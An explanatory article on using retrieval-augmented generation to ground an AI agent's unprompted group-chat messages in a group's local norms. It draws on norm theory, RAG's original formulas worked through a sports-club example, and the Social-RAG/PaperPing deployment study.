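# Retrieval-augmented generation and group norms: grounding unsolicited AI messages in chat history

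## Unsolicited messages and the norms of a group

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a store of texts for those relevant to an input and gives them to a language model as context for its output. Researchers introduced the method in 2020 for questions of fact. A later proposal would use it to guide how an AI agent behaves in a group chat. Before posting, the agent would look up what members have written in the past and how others reacted, and would use that record to write its message. The proposal matters most when nobody has asked the agent for anything, because the agent then has to judge whether the group would accept its message.

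AI agents already take part in group chats. In November 2025, according to Axios' *ChatGPT slides into our group chats*, OpenAI was piloting shared ChatGPT conversations to which people could add up to 20 users. The company Continua offered a bot that people could add to an existing chat using its phone number. Axios used the term "Clippy effect", after Microsoft's old paperclip assistant, for bots that interrupt or help too much.

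### Messages nobody asked for

A proactive message is one that an agent sends without being asked or addressed. *ProACT* (2026), a paper on agents that support people working together, formalizes the choice of whether to send one. At each turn *t*, the agent uses the conversation so far, *H<sub>t</sub>*, to choose between silence and a message *u<sub>t</sub>* that the whole group can see. It should speak only if the conversation contains evidence of a breakdown worth stepping in for, the message fits that breakdown, and the message will probably help the group make progress without disrupting a useful discussion. These conditions are sensible for a work meeting, but they leave out whether the group minds the message. A message can offend people even if it addresses a real problem briefly and at a quiet moment.

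Someone who asks a chatbot for the bus fare has shown that the topic is welcome and that now is a good time. *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026) found that people tended to agree on when an agent should send a message if it had a clear anchor, such as a participant's direct question about the fare, and disagreed more when the message could be useful at several points. Without a question, the agent has to guess the topic, timing and audience. If it guesses wrong in a group of 20, everyone has to deal with the clumsy post, not just one person as in a private chat.

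Unsolicited chat messages demand little attention. *Jarvis* (2026), which presents an agent that speaks aloud in group conversations, points out that people can skim, defer or ignore a chat message while the conversation carries on, whereas a spoken interruption takes up someone else's speaking time. But some messages do harm just by being visible, even if people only skim them.

In a hypothetical sports club's group chat, four of the 20 members write 75% of the messages. An AI agent in the chat sees that three members have not paid, and it could post a reminder naming them. The chat history contains two public reminders, both from a treasurer who left 14 months ago. The club now contacts late payers privately, and those messages do not appear in the group's history.

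Whether the agent's reminder is acceptable depends on this club's norms, even though the reminder would be true, relevant, easy to write and, from a polite model, no doubt kindly worded.

### What makes something a local norm

A local norm is a standard of acceptable conduct that members of one group expect of each other and back with approval or disapproval. *The Psychology of Normative Cognition*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines norms in general as a group's rules about what "various members in different situations" may, must or must not do. So a norm can differ from one member to another. A group might let its treasurer chase debts in front of everyone but not let ordinary members do so, and neither rule implies that a bot may.

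The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri has given an account of norms that is exact enough to apply to a case like this. Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, builds a social norm out of people's beliefs about one another:

- Empirical expectations: members believe that a sufficiently large part of the group conforms.
- Normative expectations: members believe that a sufficiently large part of the group thinks they ought to conform, and may penalise those who don't.
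- Conditional preference: members prefer to conform, on condition that they hold both of these expectations.

In the club, a member holds back from naming a debtor because she thinks the others hold back too and would disapprove if she named one. On Bicchieri's account, if she lost either belief, she would no longer have that reason to conform. People follow a convention simply because they expect others to follow it, not because they believe others think they ought to. If the club's members confirm for Saturday's match with a thumbs-up, a member who uses a tick may cause some confusion but wrongs nobody.

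A mere regularity requires even less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives the example of brushing one's teeth in the morning, which people do whether or not they expect others to do the same. Chat histories contain many such habits. For example, a member might post photographs every Sunday, though nobody would mind if he stopped. An agent that counts messages will easily find this habit and may mistake it for an obligation.

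The opposite mistake is harder to guard against, because a norm can be in force even when the behaviour it governs never appears. The same encyclopedia entry cites Colin Turnbull's 1972 study of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who hunted alone to avoid having to share their prey. An observer would have seen little sharing, even though the norm of sharing was the reason they hunted alone. Similarly, if everyone in a group respects a norm against naming debtors, the chat contains no messages naming them and no explanation of why such messages are missing.

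Norms also differ from individual preferences. Bicchieri separates people's own beliefs about what one ought to do from their beliefs about what others think one ought to do, and predicts that when the two conflict, people will act on their beliefs about others. Those beliefs can be badly wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a study in which every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they estimated that only half of other landlords would be. A group can therefore keep up a practice that most of its members privately dislike.

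Philosophers disagree about whether to call such a practice a norm. Bicchieri does, but Brennan, Eriksson, Goodin and Southwood, in a rival 2013 account that the encyclopedia sets out, require that a significant proportion of the group actually hold the attitude in question and that a significant proportion know this. Bicchieri's version is more useful for an agent trying not to give offence, since members may punish a breach of a rule they secretly dislike. However, an agent that correctly identifies the group's norms in her sense may help to sustain a practice that hardly anyone wants.

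A written rule is explicit and somebody adopted it, but it may not match what members expect. The club's constitution might include a rule that the treasurer "shall remind members of outstanding fees" without specifying whether to do it in public.

Finally, norms depend entirely on what people think, unlike the facts that RAG first dealt with. The club's bank statement shows who has paid, whatever the members think. Bicchieri illustrates the difference by imagining the last person alive on earth. A broken chair still exists in its corner, but the norms of every group she belonged to are gone, because nobody is left to hold the beliefs that made them up. The old treasurer's reminders are evidence of what members expected of each other when he wrote them, but they cannot establish what members expect now.

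### What people do and what they approve of

Past messages mostly show what people in a group do, which is not always what the group approves of. Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990), in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, gave social psychology its standard terms for this distinction. A descriptive norm is what most people do, and an injunctive norm is what most people approve or disapprove of. People confuse the two because they often coincide.

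To separate them, the psychologists studied littering, which most people disapprove of but many do anyway. In their first experiment, 139 people returned to their cars in a hospital garage with no bin and found a handbill under the windscreen wiper. When the researchers had cleaned the floor beforehand, 11% of drivers threw the handbill on the ground; when they had covered it with litter, 41% did. Some drivers had just watched a stranger, who was working with the researchers, drop a handbill, which drew their attention to the floor. Of these drivers, 6% littered in the clean garage and 54% in the dirty one. General disapproval of littering hadn't changed, but the drivers had seen what other people did there.

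It is less certain how much evidence of this kind is needed. In a second experiment, at an amusement park, 18% of visitors littered on a clean path and 10% on a path with a single handbill, possibly because the handbill drew attention to how clean the rest was, but the difference was not statistically significant. According to FORRT's *Social Norms*, a chapter in an open textbook, a 2021 replication confirmed that the state of the surroundings affects littering but found that even one piece of litter can lead people to add to it.

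The two reminders in the club's history show that the treasurer named late payers in public, but not whether members approved. Any evidence of that lies in how members reacted. An agent that copies the reminders just because they are there is acting like the drivers who littered because the garage floor already had rubbish on it.

### How local norms are

An AI system needs to search a group's chat history because norms differ between groups. If they were all the same, a developer could train a model on them once. The best large-scale evidence that they differ comes from Reddit, where each community, called a subreddit, has its own volunteer moderators. For *The Internet's Hidden Rules*, Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues (2018) collected 2.8 million comments that moderators of 100 large subreddits had removed over ten months. For each subreddit, they trained a classifier, a program that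 predicts whether that subreddit's moderators would remove a given comment. They then ran every classifier on every removed comment to estimate whether moderators of the other subreddits would have removed it too.

The researchers identified eight "macro" norms that apply in almost all the subreddits, including norms against personal attacks and racist or homophobic slurs. They drew these from comments that at least 96 of the 100 classifiers rejected. They also found 21 "meso" norms that groups of subreddits share and 15 "micro" norms particular to single communities. Several of the narrower norms conflict with ordinary politeness. In some subreddits, moderators remove comments that only say thank you, perhaps because such comments are useful only to the person being thanked. On r/AskReddit, they remove comments that cite Wikipedia in support of an argument, though no written rule forbids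 it. A chatbot that is polite and cites sources by default would break both norms.

The exact counts are somewhat uncertain because the classifiers were imperfect (their average F1 score, a combined measure of false alarms and misses, was 71.4%) and the three people who interpreted the results could not name the norm behind 32 of the 100 topics they examined. Moderators' removals also cover less than members' expectations do. Chandrasekharan and colleagues note that the method cannot detect "passive" norms, which nobody has yet thought to violate. In a chat of 20 people who know each other, many norms may be passive.

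The broad pattern, that norms differ between groups, is better supported because it also appears in written rules. Fiesler, Jiang and colleagues (2018) studied 100,000 subreddits in *Reddit Rules! Characterizing an Ecosystem of Governance* and found that rules depend on the particular community but share features across the site. Small private groups probably vary at least as much. In *LoSoNA*, a test of whether language models can adapt to a group's unstated norms, Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki (2026) give the example of college friends who respond to bad news with a practical next step or a diagnostic question, so a newcomer who offers sympathy every time seems awkward. A model could not learn from general training that it had joined a group with these norms.

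### Ways of learning the norm

An agent in the club's chat could pick up the norm in several ways. Its developers could give it fixed templates, like those of Reddit's AutoModerator, a bot that flags posts containing words from a preset list and replies with a stock explanation. Templates are predictable, but someone has to know the norm already to write them. The agent could ask the members directly, though this becomes a nuisance if it happens often. It could read the club's written rules, if there are any; Chandrasekharan and colleagues cite a figure that about half of all subreddits have none. Developers could also fine-tune the model by training it further on examples of the behaviour they want. *DiscussLLM* (2025) uses this approach to teach a model when to speak and when to stay silent in a discussion. But a chat of 20 people offers few examples to train on, and the developers would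 have to train the model again whenever the norm changed. Retrieval needs no new training, and it draws on what this particular group has written, including messages posted the same day.

However, an agent may fail to learn a group's norms from its chat history. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) placed an AI agent among other agents that enforced a hidden rule and refused to share their reasoning with anyone who broke it. The agent mostly failed to learn the rule, even with a record of its last ten rounds with the group. In the sports club, the chat history is also a poor guide, since a search for earlier reminders about money would find two messages from a former treasurer but none of the private messages that replaced them. It is unclear whether an agent that retrieves those two messages could infer from them and the rest of the chat that it should not post a third.

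## How retrieval-augmented generation works

A language model stores what it has learned in its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. It is hard to correct a single fact there or find out where it came from. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, addressed this by connecting a language model to a searchable copy of Wikipedia. Anyone running the system could then update its information by replacing text in that copy, and read the passages used to produce an answer. Developers have since changed most parts of the design, but the original is still the best place to see how past messages could affect an agent's next one, because its formulas give each retrieved passage an explicit weight.

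### Building the index

Lewis and colleagues split a December 2018 copy of English Wikipedia into about 21 million passages of 100 words each. They used a document encoder, a version of the neural network BERT, to turn each passage into an embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A query encoder, also a version of BERT, does the same for the question.

Because separate encoders handle passages and questions, a passage's embedding does not depend on the question. A computer can therefore calculate all 21 million passage embeddings in advance. They make up the index, which needed about 100 gigabytes of memory. When a question arrives, the computer has to encode only the question.

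Both encoders came from *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2020), in which Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues trained them on questions paired with passages. For each question, training raised the score of a passage that answered it relative to passages that did not. The retriever can therefore match meaning as well as wording. In the researchers' example, a Wikipedia passage answers the question "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?" by calling Sauron a villain. A search for shared words would have difficulty finding that passage. On Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries with answers from Wikipedia, the retriever placed a passage containing the answer among its top 20 for 78.4% of questions, compared with 59.1% for BM25, a standard method that matches words.

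### Finding the top k

To score a passage *z* against an input *x*, the retriever takes the inner product of their embeddings. It multiplies the two lists together position by position and adds up the results:

*s*(*x*, *z*) = **d**(*z*) · **q**(*x*)

Here **d**(*z*) is the passage's embedding and **q**(*x*) is the question's. Calculating 21 million inner products for each question would be slow, so Lewis and colleagues used an approximate search that examines only a small part of the index. This search may miss a good passage, but it runs fast enough on an ordinary processor. They retrieved 5 or 10 passages per question in training and up to 50 in testing.

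The retriever then converts the scores of these top *k* passages into weights that add up to 1:

*p<sub>η</sub>*(*z* | *x*) = *e*<sup>*s*(*x*, *z*)</sup> ÷ Σ<sub>*z′* ∈ top-*k*</sub> *e*<sup>*s*(*x*, *z′*)</sup>

The symbol *η* stands for the retriever's parameters. Because of the exponential, a passage that scores one point higher than another gets about 2.7 times the weight.

### Combining the passages

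The generator was BART, a language model with about 400 million parameters that writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The program joins each retrieved passage to the question separately, so with five passages, BART processes five inputs. The system then has to merge the five sets of predictions, and Lewis and colleagues tried two ways of doing so.

RAG-Sequence treats a single passage as the source of the whole output:

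*p*(*y* | *x*) ≈ Σ<sub>*z* ∈ top-*k*</sub> *p<sub>η</sub>*(*z* | *x*) ∏<sub>*i*</sub> *p<sub>θ</sub>*(*y<sub>i</sub>* | *x*, *z*, *y*<sub>1:*i*−1</sub>)

*θ* stands for BART's parameters and *y<sub>i</sub>* for the *i*-th token of the output *y*. For each passage, the formula multiplies the token probabilities to get the probability that BART would write the entire output from that passage, then multiplies the result by the passage's weight. It then adds up these weighted probabilities for all the passages.

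RAG-Token mixes the passages afresh at every token:

*p*(*y* | *x*) ≈ ∏<sub>*i*</sub> Σ<sub>*z* ∈ top-*k*</sub> *p<sub>η</sub>*(*z* | *x*) *p<sub>θ</sub>*(*y<sub>i</sub>* | *x*, *z*, *y*<sub>1:*i*−1</sub>)

RAG-Token differs from RAG-Sequence only in putting the sum inside the product, which lets an output combine facts from different passages. Suppose an output needs two one-token facts, and there are two equally weighted passages. The first passage makes the first fact certain and the second impossible, and the second passage does the reverse. RAG-Sequence gives the output a probability of 0, because neither passage supports both facts. RAG-Token gives it ½ × ½ = ¼.

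Lewis and colleagues saw this kind of mixing when RAG-Token wrote a quiz clue about Ernest Hemingway. One passage had the most influence as the model began the title *The Sun Also Rises*, and another as it began *A Farewell to Arms*. After the first token of each title, the passages had about equal influence. BART could complete the titles without any passage, so retrieval seems to have steered it towards information already stored in its parameters.

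### A calculation for the sports club

The same arithmetic applies to the sports club's unpaid fees. Suppose the agent searches the chat for messages about late payment and retrieves three: two public reminders from the former treasurer and a recent message in which the new treasurer asks members to contact her privately about money. The messages score 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by this total gives the weights.

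| Retrieved message | Score | Weight | Chance of a public reminder given this message | Weight × chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Former treasurer's first reminder | 2 | 0.67 | 0.9 | 0.599 |
| Former treasurer's second reminder | 1 | 0.24 | 0.8 | 0.196 |
| New treasurer's request for privacy | 0 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.009 |
| Combined | | 1.00 | | 0.80 |

The agent would post a public reminder with a probability of about 0.80. (The two formulas agree here, since the example treats the output as a single choice.)

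The new treasurer's message is the only evidence of how the club handles late payment now, yet it has almost no effect. If it had scored 2 and the first reminder 0, the same three messages would have given a combined chance of 0.34. The score measures how well a message matches the search, and the formula has no other term for a message's date or its author's authority. BART also processes each message separately, so the old reminders and the newer request are never in its input together.

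### Training without the right passage

Lewis and colleagues trained the system on pairs of questions and answers without marking which passage to retrieve. They adjusted the parameters to reduce the sum of −log *p*(*y* | *x*) over all the pairs, which makes the correct answers more probable. This trains the retriever as well as the generator because *p*(*y* | *x*) depends on the passage weights, and giving more weight to a helpful passage makes the correct answer more likely.

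*REALM* (2020), which describes a slightly earlier system with a similar structure, works out what happens to each passage's score. A training step pushes the score up or down by an amount proportional to

*r*(*z*) = [ *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*) ÷ *p*(*y* | *x*) − 1 ] × *p*(*z* | *x*)

A passage's score therefore rises if the correct answer is more probable with that passage than it is on the weighted average of all the passages. In the club example, if the training data gave the public reminder as the correct output, *r* would be about +0.08 for the first reminder, because 0.9 is more than 0.80, and about −0.08 for the new treasurer's message. If the correct output were instead "no public reminder", *r* for the new treasurer's message would be about +0.32.

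The method doesn't need labels for passages, but it needs correct outputs. Human annotators supplied them for Natural Questions. A developer working with a chat history might use whatever members posted next, but this would train the retriever to find messages that predict what members do rather than what they approve of.

Karpukhin and colleagues had also already trained the retriever on questions with labelled passages. According to *REALM*, a retriever that starts out poor can return irrelevant passages, which the generator learns to ignore, and the retriever then gets no useful signal to improve. Even with their pre-trained retriever, Lewis and colleagues had a similar problem in early experiments on tasks such as story writing. The retriever began to return the same passages whatever the input, and the system did no better than BART alone. They suggested that stories may depend less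 on specific facts, or that longer outputs may give the retriever a weaker signal. Writing a tactful chat message could also depend less on specific facts.

Lewis and colleagues trained only the query encoder and BART. If they had also changed the document encoder, the stored embeddings would no longer have matched it, and they would have had to re-encode all 21 million passages repeatedly. REALM's developers did this for 13 million passages every several hundred training steps. *End-to-End Training of Multi-Document Reader and Retriever for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2021) describes a system that used eight graphics processors for training and another eight just for re-encoding. Lewis and colleagues got strong results without re-encoding.

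However, their document encoder was both trained and used on Wikipedia. In *Improving the Domain Adaptation of Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Models*, Siriwardhana, Weerasekera and colleagues (2022) tried the same design on questions about 10,000 conversations. With the document encoder fixed, the system matched the reference answer exactly for 12.09% of questions. When they trained that encoder too, exact matches rose to 24.25%, and the share of questions with the answer in the top five passages rose from 22.73% to 46.01%. On news articles, the same change raised exact matches only from 7.26% to 8.39%. A retriever that works well on an encyclopedia may therefore work badly on conversations, even when the questions are about facts.

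### What the 2020 experiments found

Lewis and colleagues' RAG-Sequence, which had 626 million parameters, exactly matched a reference answer for 44.5% of the test questions in Natural Questions, a record at the time. A system that used Karpukhin and colleagues' retriever but copied its answers from the passages scored 41.5%. T5, a language model with 11 billion parameters but no search, scored 36.6% at best.

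The system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. A system that can only copy text from the passages would have answered none of them. BART could work from clues in the passages or from what it learned in training.

The researchers also had the system write clues for the quiz show Jeopardy!, in which contestants guess a person or thing from a fact about it. Human evaluators compared 452 pairs of clues, one from RAG-Token and one from BART alone. They judged RAG's clue more factual in 42.7% of pairs and BART's in 7.1%. They rated both clues good in 11.7% and both poor in 17.7%, and reached no majority verdict in the remaining 20.8%.

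The experiment most relevant to group norms tested whether new text alone could update the system. Lewis and colleagues built a second index from a December 2016 copy of Wikipedia. They listed 82 political offices whose holders had changed between the dates of the two copies and, without retraining anything, asked questions such as "Who is the President of Peru?" with each index in turn.

| | Correct about the 2016 leaders | Correct about the 2018 leaders |
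|---|---|---|
| With the 2016 index | 70% | 4% |
| With the 2018 index | 12% | 68% |

Replacing the stored text was enough to change the answers. The system also depended closely on its index, since with the older one it almost never named the current leader. The researchers removed the old Wikipedia when they put in the new one. But a chat history only grows, so the former treasurer's reminders stay in the index alongside everything members have posted since.

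### What current systems changed

Most developers no longer train the generator for retrieval. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, a survey of the field, describe the usual arrangement as a frozen language model, one whose parameters stay as they are, with the retrieved passages pasted into its prompt. Ram, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, had shown how well this could work. They placed a retrieved passage in front of the text that an unmodified model was continuing, and the model's predictions improved about as much as if it had had two to three times as many parameters. With *k* passages in one prompt, the formula becomes

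*p*(*y* | *x*) = ∏<sub>*i*</sub> *p<sub>θ</sub>*(*y<sub>i</sub>* | *z*<sub>1</sub>, …, *z<sub>k</sub>*, *x*, *y*<sub>1:*i*−1</sub>)

RAG systems no longer sum over passages, though the method did not disappear at once. *RA-DIT* (2023) presents a system that still ran one prompt per passage and averaged the results, weighted by relevance score. But using a single prompt for all the passages is simpler, and it works with commercial models whose internal workings developers cannot change.

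With this change, if all three messages are in the prompt with their dates and authors, the club's agent can infer that the new treasurer's request came later and replaces the earlier practice. The original design could not do this. However, nobody can now see how much each message counted, because the retriever's score affects only whether a message gets into the prompt and perhaps where it goes, and the model weighs the messages internally. Tang and colleagues also warn that models use long prompts less well, especially material in the middle. If a chat is short enough, a developer can skip the search and give the model the whole history.

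Many systems now use hybrid search, which runs both embedding search and word matching and merges their rankings. Embeddings are good at paraphrase, while word matching is good at names and rare terms, and a club's chat is likely to contain plenty of both. When Lewis and colleagues replaced their embedding-based retriever with BM25, a word-matching method, RAG-Sequence's score on the development questions of Natural Questions fell from 44.0% to 31.8%. BM25 did slightly better on a fact-checking task (75.1% against 74.5%), perhaps because the claims were full of names.

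Reciprocal rank fusion is a common way to merge the rankings from word matching and embeddings. Each passage gets 1 ÷ (*c* + its rank) from each method, where *c* is a constant, often 60, and the system adds the two numbers. A passage that ranks first for word matching and third for embeddings gets 1/61 + 1/63, or about 0.032. One that ranks first for word matching but is missing from the embedding list gets only about 0.016.

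Merging the two rankings helps on average, but not for every query. *The Fusion Tax* (Chauhan and Agarwal, 2026) tested hybrid search on seven document collections. For 13% to 48% of queries, depending on the collection, even the best merging method placed relevant documents lower than the better of the two individual rankings did. The study did not check whether the generated answers also got worse.

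After the search, many systems rerank the results. *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (Oche, Folashade and colleagues, 2025) calls the similarity of embeddings "a coarse proxy for relevance". A reranker processes the query and a passage together, which is more accurate but slower, so developers use it only on passages the search has already found. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that the organisers of a research competition built for participants. Two retrievers each returned 1,000 passages, reciprocal rank fusion merged the lists, language models reordered the merged list, and the top 100 passages went to the generator.

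In the newest systems, the language model also controls whether to search, what to search for and when to stop. The club's agent could find the old reminders, identify that they all came from one person, and search again for anything his successor had posted about money. Tang and colleagues point out that researchers still test such systems mainly on collections like Natural Questions, whose Wikipedia text is older than the models. Part of every score therefore reflects what the model learned in training. A private chat, by contrast, should not be in the model's training data.

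### Four assumptions behind the method

Retrieval suited answering questions from Wikipedia because there was a question, somebody had written down the answer, text similar to the question was usually relevant, and the source was broadly reliable. None of these conditions is guaranteed in a group chat, and better search or a newer model does not by itself create them.

An agent that is considering an unprompted post has no user question to search with, so its developers have to decide what it should use as a query. It could use the latest messages, a draft of its own reminder, or a question such as "How does this club deal with late payers?", and each would retrieve different messages. Using the draft is particularly risky because the messages most similar to a public reminder are other public reminders, so the agent would mostly find precedents for what it already planned to do.

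The answers in Natural Questions were also short enough to look up. *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering* (2019) describes the version that later systems used, which kept only questions with answers of at most five tokens. One asks what "zip" stands for in "zip code" ("Zone Improvement Plan"). A club's chat may contain no sentence that states its norm about debts, but a basic retriever returns its top *k* messages anyway, however little they help. Lewis and colleagues tried adding an empty "null document" to represent finding nothing useful, but dropped it because it did not improve results. When the retrieved passages didn't help with a Wikipedia question, BART could sometimes answer from what it had learned in training. A model that did the same in the club's chat would apply general good manners instead of the club's own norms.

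Even on Wikipedia, a passage can match the words of a query without giving evidence for the answer. *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering* notes that a search for evidence that Alabama has seven congressional districts can return a passage about Alabama being one of seven states with a certain food tax. In a chat, the evidence for a query about fees might be a member's "ouch" in response to the former treasurer's reminder, or the silence that followed, and neither shares any words with the query. Social-RAG, a later system designed for groups, therefore has to draw on reactions and replies as well as the messages themselves.

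Lewis and colleagues acknowledged that Wikipedia will probably never be entirely accurate or free of bias. Sharma's *Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reviews work showing that irrelevant passages can make outputs worse and that attackers can control outputs by planting passages. But a chat history can mislead an agent even if every message in it is genuine and accurate. The former treasurer's reminders may well have been both, and checking their facts would not reveal that they no longer reflect the club's norms.

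## Building an index of a group's social signals

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) designed Social-RAG for AI agents that post in group chats unprompted. The method keeps replies connected to the messages they answer, since a reply such as "ouch" is of little use to an agent without that connection. They tested it with PaperPing, an agent that recommends academic papers to research groups on Slack, a workplace chat service. PaperPing uses social signals, which are evidence of a group's preferences from its interactions, such as an emoji reaction, a reply or a link that somebody chose to share.

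Social-RAG automates roughly the routine that the researchers learned about in initial interviews with 13 people who discussed research in group chats. Before posting a paper, interviewees looked at what colleagues had shared earlier and how the group had responded. They liked to explain how the paper related to the group's discussions and to tag anyone who might be interested, though some called writing these explanations "free labor".

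### From shared links to a message

PaperPing first searches a channel's history for links to academic papers. For each paper, it stores an embedding, the messages that mention the paper, who wrote them and when, the emoji reactions, and any comments in the thread below. It also adds details such as the paper's authors, their institutions and its citations from Semantic Scholar, a public research database. To protect members' privacy, the researchers gave PaperPing access only to interactions around messages that shared a paper.

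Only some of these papers influence what it recommends. If *R<sub>i</sub>* is the number of positive emoji reactions to paper *i*, and *C<sub>i</sub>* is the number of comments on it from members, PaperPing works from the set

*S* = { *i* : *R<sub>i</sub>* ≥ 1 or *C<sub>i</sub>* ≥ 1 }

The system sends recent papers from *S* to a recommendation service, which returns new papers that resemble them. The rule counts comments regardless of their content, so a member who replies "I don't believe these results" makes similar papers more likely to appear.

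Once PaperPing has a new paper to post, it searches the index again for reasons the group might care about it. It looks for earlier papers in the channel that have a similar topic, shared authors or a citation link to the new one, and for the threads where members discussed them. It checks whether the new paper's authors or venue came up in the channel during the past three months. It also looks for members who shared or liked similar papers. If it finds too many signals, it picks a few using ranking rules that the researchers developed over months of piloting.

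These searches all look for reasons to recommend a paper that PaperPing has already selected, so they carry the same risk as searching with a draft reminder. The risk matters little when the worst outcome is a dull recommendation.

OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then writes the message through a chain of up to four prompts. One summarises the paper and congratulates any author who belongs to the channel. Another relates the paper to one members discussed earlier, and a third explains why a particular member might like it. The last shortens the results to a character limit and bolds up to three key phrases. The finished message tags the member and links to the old thread so that anyone can check the connection.

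This chain can lose the connections that the index preserves. In an example that Wang and colleagues published, with invented social details, the final prompt included the fact that a member had liked a paper called *Safer-Instruct*, but the output listed her as having liked *EvalLM*, the paper that PaperPing was recommending to her. The researchers may have introduced the error when they edited the example for publication. If the model made it, the summary turned a true record of her reaction into a false one and showed it to her colleagues with her name attached.

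Finally, PaperPing posts the message, and members can react or reply as they would to a colleague. These responses go into the index too. Wang and colleagues wanted everyone to see this feedback so that members would also learn about each other's interests.

### Why extract items at all?

Wang and colleagues tried a simpler agent that retrieved stretches of conversation and pasted them into the prompt. They found that it "performed poorly", though they published no figures. They say this is because much of the relevant knowledge in groups is implicit in who reacted to what, and a search for similar text does not pick that up.

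Later models have weakened the case for extraction. In *One Assistant, Many Memories*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used 80,299 messages from 50 real Chinese group chats that included an AI assistant to test whether systems could recall facts from a chat and whether they could use those facts to carry out requests, such as drafting a plan for the group. All the retrieval and memory systems used the same language model, GPT-5.6-terra. On the requests, giving the model the full history scored 0.43 out of 1. Retrieving raw messages scored 0.37 with word matching and 0.36 with embeddings. Six memory systems that extract, summarise or reorganise the history before searching it scored between 0.14 and 0.27.

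One of those six, EverMemOS, had recalled 62% of the facts, compared with 57% for full context. So its index contained the information, but the model often failed to apply it. Across the memory systems, 64% of the facts that replies should have used but didn't were already in the model's prompt.

The agent in *Grounding Collaborative Agents in Group Cognition* (Tan, Wan and colleagues, 2026) also has no prebuilt memory. It searches raw messages by keyword, author, thread or date, reads the results, and searches again before writing a briefing on the state of a team's work. On synthetic team histories, its briefings covered 32.5% of the points they should have contained, practically tied with the best memory system at 32.0% and ahead of full context at 24.9%. The two benchmarks gave different results for full context, perhaps because they set different tasks and used different models.

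Neither result shows that PaperPing's index was a mistake, because most of the memory systems replace a conversation with a rewritten version, whereas PaperPing keeps the original messages and attaches information to them. The messages in both benchmarks also lack emoji reactions, which are much of what Social-RAG was meant to capture. They include only text, authors, times and, in Tan and colleagues' benchmark, reply links. On present evidence, the safest design is probably to keep every original message and use the index to find it, together with its replies and reactions.

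Extraction is also much easier for papers than for conduct. A link to a paper is easy to identify, and two links to the same paper clearly refer to the same thing. The sports club's history has no equivalent marker for "naming a late payer in public", so an extraction program would have to recognise "Tom, Priya, subs please!" as an example. If it filed the message under "payment reminders" instead, it would group public naming with the new treasurer's request that members contact her privately, and lose the one distinction that matters here.

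Chat platforms might not let developers build such an index. In May 2025, Slack limited newly installed commercial apps from outside its official store to one request for channel history a minute, with at most 15 messages per request (*Rate limit changes for non-Marketplace apps*, 2025). At that rate, an app would need about 22 hours to read 20,000 messages. The limit does not affect a customer's own internal app, which could read them in under a minute.

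The accompanying change in Slack's terms goes further by prohibiting persistent copies and indexes of data obtained through Slack's programming interfaces, as well as the use of that data in large language models, according to National Law Review's *Salesforce Locks Down Slack Data* (2025). Glean, a workplace search company, complained that its customers could no longer add Slack data to their search index, according to Cyprus Mail's *Salesforce blocks AI rivals from using Slack data according to reports* (2025). Slack's alternative is a live search service that lets apps query messages without storing them. An agent that relied on this service would have to match messages to their reactions and replies again for every post, which is closer to Tan and colleagues' approach than to PaperPing's.

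### Eighteen channels

Wang and colleagues ran PaperPing in 18 Slack channels, mostly for three months or longer. The channels belonged to labs, project teams, seminars and interest groups, and together had over 500 members. PaperPing made 832 recommendations. The researchers got in-depth feedback from 28 members, only about one in 20 of the people who saw its posts. They recruited these members through social media and word of mouth and paid them in gift cards. Ten joined the study after PaperPing was already running, including some who had barely used it, which reduces the bias towards enthusiasts.

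These participants reviewed 136 of the recommended papers. They marked 75.7% as relevant to their group and 59.6% as relevant to themselves. The gap makes sense, since a paper can suit a lab without suiting everyone in it. But the group figure relies on individual members' estimates of what their colleagues would find relevant, which can be wrong.

The participants also compared four ways of presenting each paper:

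- a short summary of the paper
- the social signals, set out in a fixed template
- the template plus the summary
- PaperPing's own message, in which the language model combined signals and summary

Both versions that combined signals with a summary helped readers judge a paper's relevance to the group significantly better than the summary alone did. However, PaperPing's message did not differ significantly from the plain template with a summary. Some participants preferred the template because the model's interpretations seemed speculative. One said the template "felt a little bit more objective".

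The template without a summary did worse than both combined versions on every measure except conciseness. Knowing that a colleague liked a similar paper doesn't help readers much if they can't tell what the new paper is about.

Eleven of the 18 channels kept PaperPing for more than six months after the study ended, which is good evidence that their members found it useful or at least tolerable. In the questionnaire, 75% of participants wanted to continue using it, and 54% agreed that it fitted in with their group's dynamics, while 18% disagreed. Wang and colleagues report that fewer participants said they often engaged with PaperPing's recommendations (25%) than with other members' (50%), and more said they did not (46% compared with 18%).

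Activity in individual channels varied a great deal:

| Channel | Papers shared by members, before and after installation | Emoji reactions, before and after | PaperPing's posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (lab) | 20, then 89 | 23, then 127 | 64 |
| 9 (lab) | 3, then 1 | 0, then 3 | 102 |
| 15 (lab) | 233, then 41 | 249, then 40 | 6 |
| 17 (common interest) | 19, then 0 | 34, then 3 | 21 |

Members of channel 7 clearly shared more papers after PaperPing arrived, and one of them said that its posts reminded people to share. However, the periods before and after installation may differ in length, so the counts are not rates, and there were no comparison channels without PaperPing.

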